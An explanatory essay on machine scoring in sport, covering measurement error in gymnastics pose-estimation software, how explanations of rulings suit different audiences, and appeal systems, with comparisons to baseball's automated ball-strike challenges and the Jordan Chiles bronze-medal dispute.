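An encoding error can be hard to spot when the measurement is accurate. For example, a rule might require a gymnast to reach a certain angle at some point during a leap, while the program averages the angle over the whole flight. The program would locate the joints correctly and use the right limit, but it would give no credit to a gymnast who reached the position only briefly. Developers can catch such errors before the event by running the program on performances whose correct rulings are known.

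To tell whether a panel made a mistake or followed a lenient convention, officials have to measure the position against the written limit and review past rulings. A second opinion from judges who work by eye isn't enough, because they will probably share the convention and agree with the original panel. This work takes days, so organisers should do it before the event.

If panels have long been lenient, the fairest course during a competition is usually to keep the standard that athletes trained for. This takes away the advantage of a gymnast who learned to meet the written limit. If the federation had clearly announced that it would enforce the limit, her complaint is strong and the federation should enforce it. Otherwise, a mid-season software update is a poor way to introduce a new standard. After the Rotterdam championships, outsiders couldn't settle the question about measurement because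 nobody had published the angles.

### An invented example: three degrees short

Suppose a position counts only if the hip angle is at least 135°. The machine measures 132°, with a standard error of 3°, and rejects the position, but the panel credits it.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and average zero, and officials know nothing else about the angle, the chance that it met the rule is

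P = 1 − Φ((135 − 132)/3) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The machine is probably right, but it will be wrong in about one such case in six.

This changes if the machine has a systematic error. If it reads 3° too low for gymnasts with this build, the best estimate of the angle is 135° and the chance rises to 50%. If it reads 3° too high, the best estimate is 129° and the chance falls to about 2%. Averaging several frames would make the margin look smaller without removing the systematic error. Organisers have to find such errors beforehand by comparing the machine with a more accurate method on many gymnasts.

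Taking the gymnast's record into account would be statistically sound but unfair. If her angle in this position averages 140°, with a standard deviation of 4°, combining that with the measurement raises the chance to about 48%, while it would stay at 16% for an unknown gymnast with the same measurement.

The organiser still has to decide what to do with a 16% chance. They could credit the position only if the machine measures at least 135°, or allow for error by crediting any measurement of 130° or more. The table shows how often a gymnast would get credit under each policy if the machine has no systematic error.

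| True angle | Credit from a measured 135° | Credit from a measured 130° |
|---|---|---|
| 140° | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 135° | 50% | 95% |
| 131° | 9% | 63% |

Under the stricter policy, a gymnast who exactly meets the rule loses credit half the time. The tolerance nearly solves that problem, but it also gives credit to most gymnasts at 131°, and coaches may start to treat 130° as the real limit. A third option is to let the panel's ruling stand whenever the measurement falls between 130° and 140°, much as cricket does with the umpire's decision on close calls. An organiser can defend any of these policies if they announce it beforehand, but not if they choose it after seeing whose medal depends on it.

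Suppose a check by hand also gives 132°, the machine has no known systematic error, and the program applied the written rule correctly. Officials look at 40 earlier positions that the machine measured between 130° and 135° and find that panels credited 34 of them. If the measurements are evenly spread over that range, only about 9 of the 40 positions would have truly reached 135°. The panel was therefore following a lenient convention, and the federation has to decide whether to keep it.

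### What to show each person

People want different amounts of detail from an explanation. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Generating Expertise-Specific Explanations in Cricket Pose Estimation*, Sharma Kumar (2025) asked 17 people to rate nine versions of automated feedback on a single frame of a cricketer's cover drive, a batting stroke. The versions came in three formats, each with one, five or nearly ten corrections. The simplest format was a marked picture with plain instructions. The intermediate one compared the player's joint angles with ideal ones, and the most complex was a dashboard that also showed how much each joint had affected the model's output.

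Beginners preferred the simplest format with one correction. For usefulness, experts gave the dashboards with the most corrections close to 5 and the beginners' favourite about 2. Beginners found a single correction in a complex format more useful than many corrections in the simple one, so the amount of information seemed to matter more to them than how technical it was.

In this small study, Sharma Kumar recruited people through personal contacts, let them classify their own expertise, and measured their preferences rather than their ability to spot mistakes. The therapists and students who preferred feature rankings to counterfactuals made more errors with the rankings. One cricketer also objected that there are many ways to play a cover drive. Changing the format of the explanation would not resolve that objection, because it is about the standard.

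An elite gymnast may know little about computer vision, so a dashboard of joint contributions would probably not help her. In the invented example, she needs to be told in one sentence that the position earned no credit because her hip angle was 132° and the rule requires 135°. She also needs to see the angle drawn on the frame, with the margin of 3° beside it.

A gymnast's coach needs to know what to contest, and a coach with two minutes left can't search through ten joint angles. The most useful display would list every element the jury credited next to the planned routine, with any differences marked.

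A judge reviewing the ruling needs the footage, the joint positions marked by the software, the margin of error and a view from another camera. She should see the machine's score only after recording her own. Spectators need a picture they can understand in seconds, such as the measured angle beside the limit, with the margin of error drawn as a band. A single sharp line would hide that margin, a mistake Collins and Evans criticised in tennis. All four displays should come from the same record, or the gymnast and the judge could argue about different measurements.

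### Two ways to appeal

In experiments, people cared more about being able to appeal than about getting an explanation. Appeals can work in very different ways, and the table compares the gymnastics rules for 2026 and 2027 with baseball's.

| | Gymnastics inquiry | Baseball challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | A coach or other authorised team member; from 2027, exceptionally the gymnast | The batter, pitcher or catcher |
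| Grounds | The difficulty score of the team's own gymnast | A ball or strike call |
| Time limit | Two minutes on an electronic device | About two seconds |
| Cost | 300 Swiss francs, then 500, then 1,000 each; free if the score rises | One of the team's two challenges, unless the call was wrong |
| Who decides | The president of the superior jury, from official video | The camera system |
| Possible result | The score rises, falls or stays the same | The call changes or stands |
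| Further appeal | None | None |

A challenge in baseball can take only about 15 seconds because it raises a single question and the player has just seen the pitch. According to MLB's rules summary, 12 cameras track the ball, and the pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches any part of the zone. Spectators see the result as an animation.

In the 2026 regular season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge only calls they think are mistaken, so the 54% overturn rate is not the umpires' error rate across all calls. In the 2025 spring trial, players challenged 2.6% of the pitches that umpires called.

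Teams keep a challenge when they are right, so a team that wins 54% of its challenges could expect to make about 4.3 before losing both. The two teams together averaged about that many, so players apparently saved many for important moments. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) found that teams challenged more in the playoffs, when more was at stake.

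The drawback of an appeals system is that a wrong call stands unless someone notices it and takes the risk of challenging it. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. By one estimate, the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, and Cleveland lost 13.4. An appeals system can therefore reward skill at appealing, which is separate from skill at pitching or batting.

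Gymnastics has a similar problem, made worse because scores come without reasons. A coach files an inquiry by selecting the gymnast's name on the device. A coach who can't see which elements the jury credited has to guess whether an inquiry is worth the fee and the risk of a lower score. Three failed inquiries in one competition would cost a federation 1,800 francs, which matters more to a small federation than to a rich one.

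The grounds for appeal are also too narrow for a sport that uses machines. Nobody can appeal an execution score. The system blocks one automatically only if two judges' marks are more than 2.0 points apart, and officials have only ten seconds to stop an impossible score by hand. If software began to measure execution faults, a gymnast could lose 0.5 points because the software misplaced a joint, and have no way to contest the deduction. Organisers should allow appeals against anything a machine measures. This would bring more appeals, but fees or a limit on challenges can keep them manageable.

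The reviewer also has to be independent of whatever produced the score. Baseball's machine can review an umpire's call because it didn't make that call. If a machine determines a gymnast's difficulty score, running the same software on the same footage will normally repeat any error, so somebody has to check the measurement by hand or with a different system. Gymnastics also gives an inquiry less scrutiny than a blocked score, since the president can decide an inquiry alone.

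### The Jordan Chiles case

The long dispute over Jordan Chiles's medal shows why an appeals process needs a reliable record of its own steps. In the Olympic floor final on 5 August 2024, an inquiry added 0.1 to her score and moved her into third place. Ana Bărbosu of Romania, who had been third, appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), arguing that the inquiry had missed the one-minute deadline.

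CAS restored the original score, relying on timing data from Omega that put the inquiry four seconds late, Particle News reports. Bărbosu received the medal in Bucharest the next week. Chiles's side later obtained video that they say shows the inquiry at 47 seconds rather than Omega's 64. Both times could be right if the coach spoke at 47 seconds and an official registered the inquiry at 64. The outcome would then depend on which moment the rule refers to. Software developers make a similar choice when they decide which moment of a leap to measure.

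CAS wouldn't consider the video after its Olympic procedure had closed. In *Jordan Chiles Prevails in Challenge to Arbitration Ruling That Revoked Bronze Medal* (2026), Chiles's American law firm, Gibson Dunn, blames a rushed process for keeping out key evidence. On 23 January 2026, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court set the CAS decision aside. Homburger, her Swiss law firm, says this is only the sixth such revision the court has granted since 1989.

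The court didn't give Chiles the medal. *Federal Supreme Court Annuls CAS Award in Jordan Chiles Case* explains that the CAS panel must consider the new evidence but can still review all the facts and law. The court also dismissed an appeal by Sabrina Maneca-Voinea, who had finished fifth, according to Fox Mandal. In January, the Salina Post (2026) reported that the rehearing was expected to take at least a year. Black Information Network's *Gymnast Awarded Jordan Chiles' Olympic Bronze Suspended Two Years* (2026) reports that Chiles was still fighting for the medal on 6 November. Bărbosu's suspension is for anti-doping whereabouts violations and is unrelated to the score.

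The current gymnastics rules would prevent most of this. The electronic device starts timing when the score appears and automatically rejects late inquiries. If it fails, an official records the time by hand. FIG also made decisions on inquiries final, with no appeal to CAS. This spares athletes years of uncertainty about a medal but leaves them without a remedy if the device or the president makes a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the result final but have disputed rulings reviewed after the event by independent experts who could order changes to the software and the rules.

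### Signs that the process is failing

One warning sign is a reason that changes on appeal. Suppose an athlete is told that her hip angle was too small. A check by hand shows that the angle was fine, but the reviewer upholds the ruling because her leap was too low. The review may have found a real fault that the first ruling missed. But if this happens often, officials are probably looking for ways to defend the machine's scores. Organisers should record the original reason for each ruling and count how often reviewers uphold a ruling after finding that reason wrong.

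Overrides that nearly all change scores in the same direction are also suspicious. Suppose officials change 12 of the machine's rulings, and 11 of the changes favour the athlete. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time. The machine may be too strict, or the officials too lenient. But athletes rarely complain about scores that are too high, so rulings changed on appeal will mostly favour them. To avoid this distortion, organisers should have officials check a random sample of rulings.

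Officials never overruling the machine is just as worrying. If the machine is right on 95% of close calls, it should make about 20 errors in 400 of them. No overrides in those 400 calls would suggest that officials have stopped checking.

Complaints may fall because scores have improved or because coaches have decided that inquiries aren't worth the fee. Random checks can show which, because the error rate would fall only if scores had improved. Organisers should also compare the success rates of inquiries from rich and poor federations, and look for elements that earn credit at one event but not at the next, even though the rules haven't changed.

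If the checks point to a fault in the machine, organisers should stop using it for the affected element and tell teams that they have done so. The panel can judge that element without the machine until organisers find the cause.
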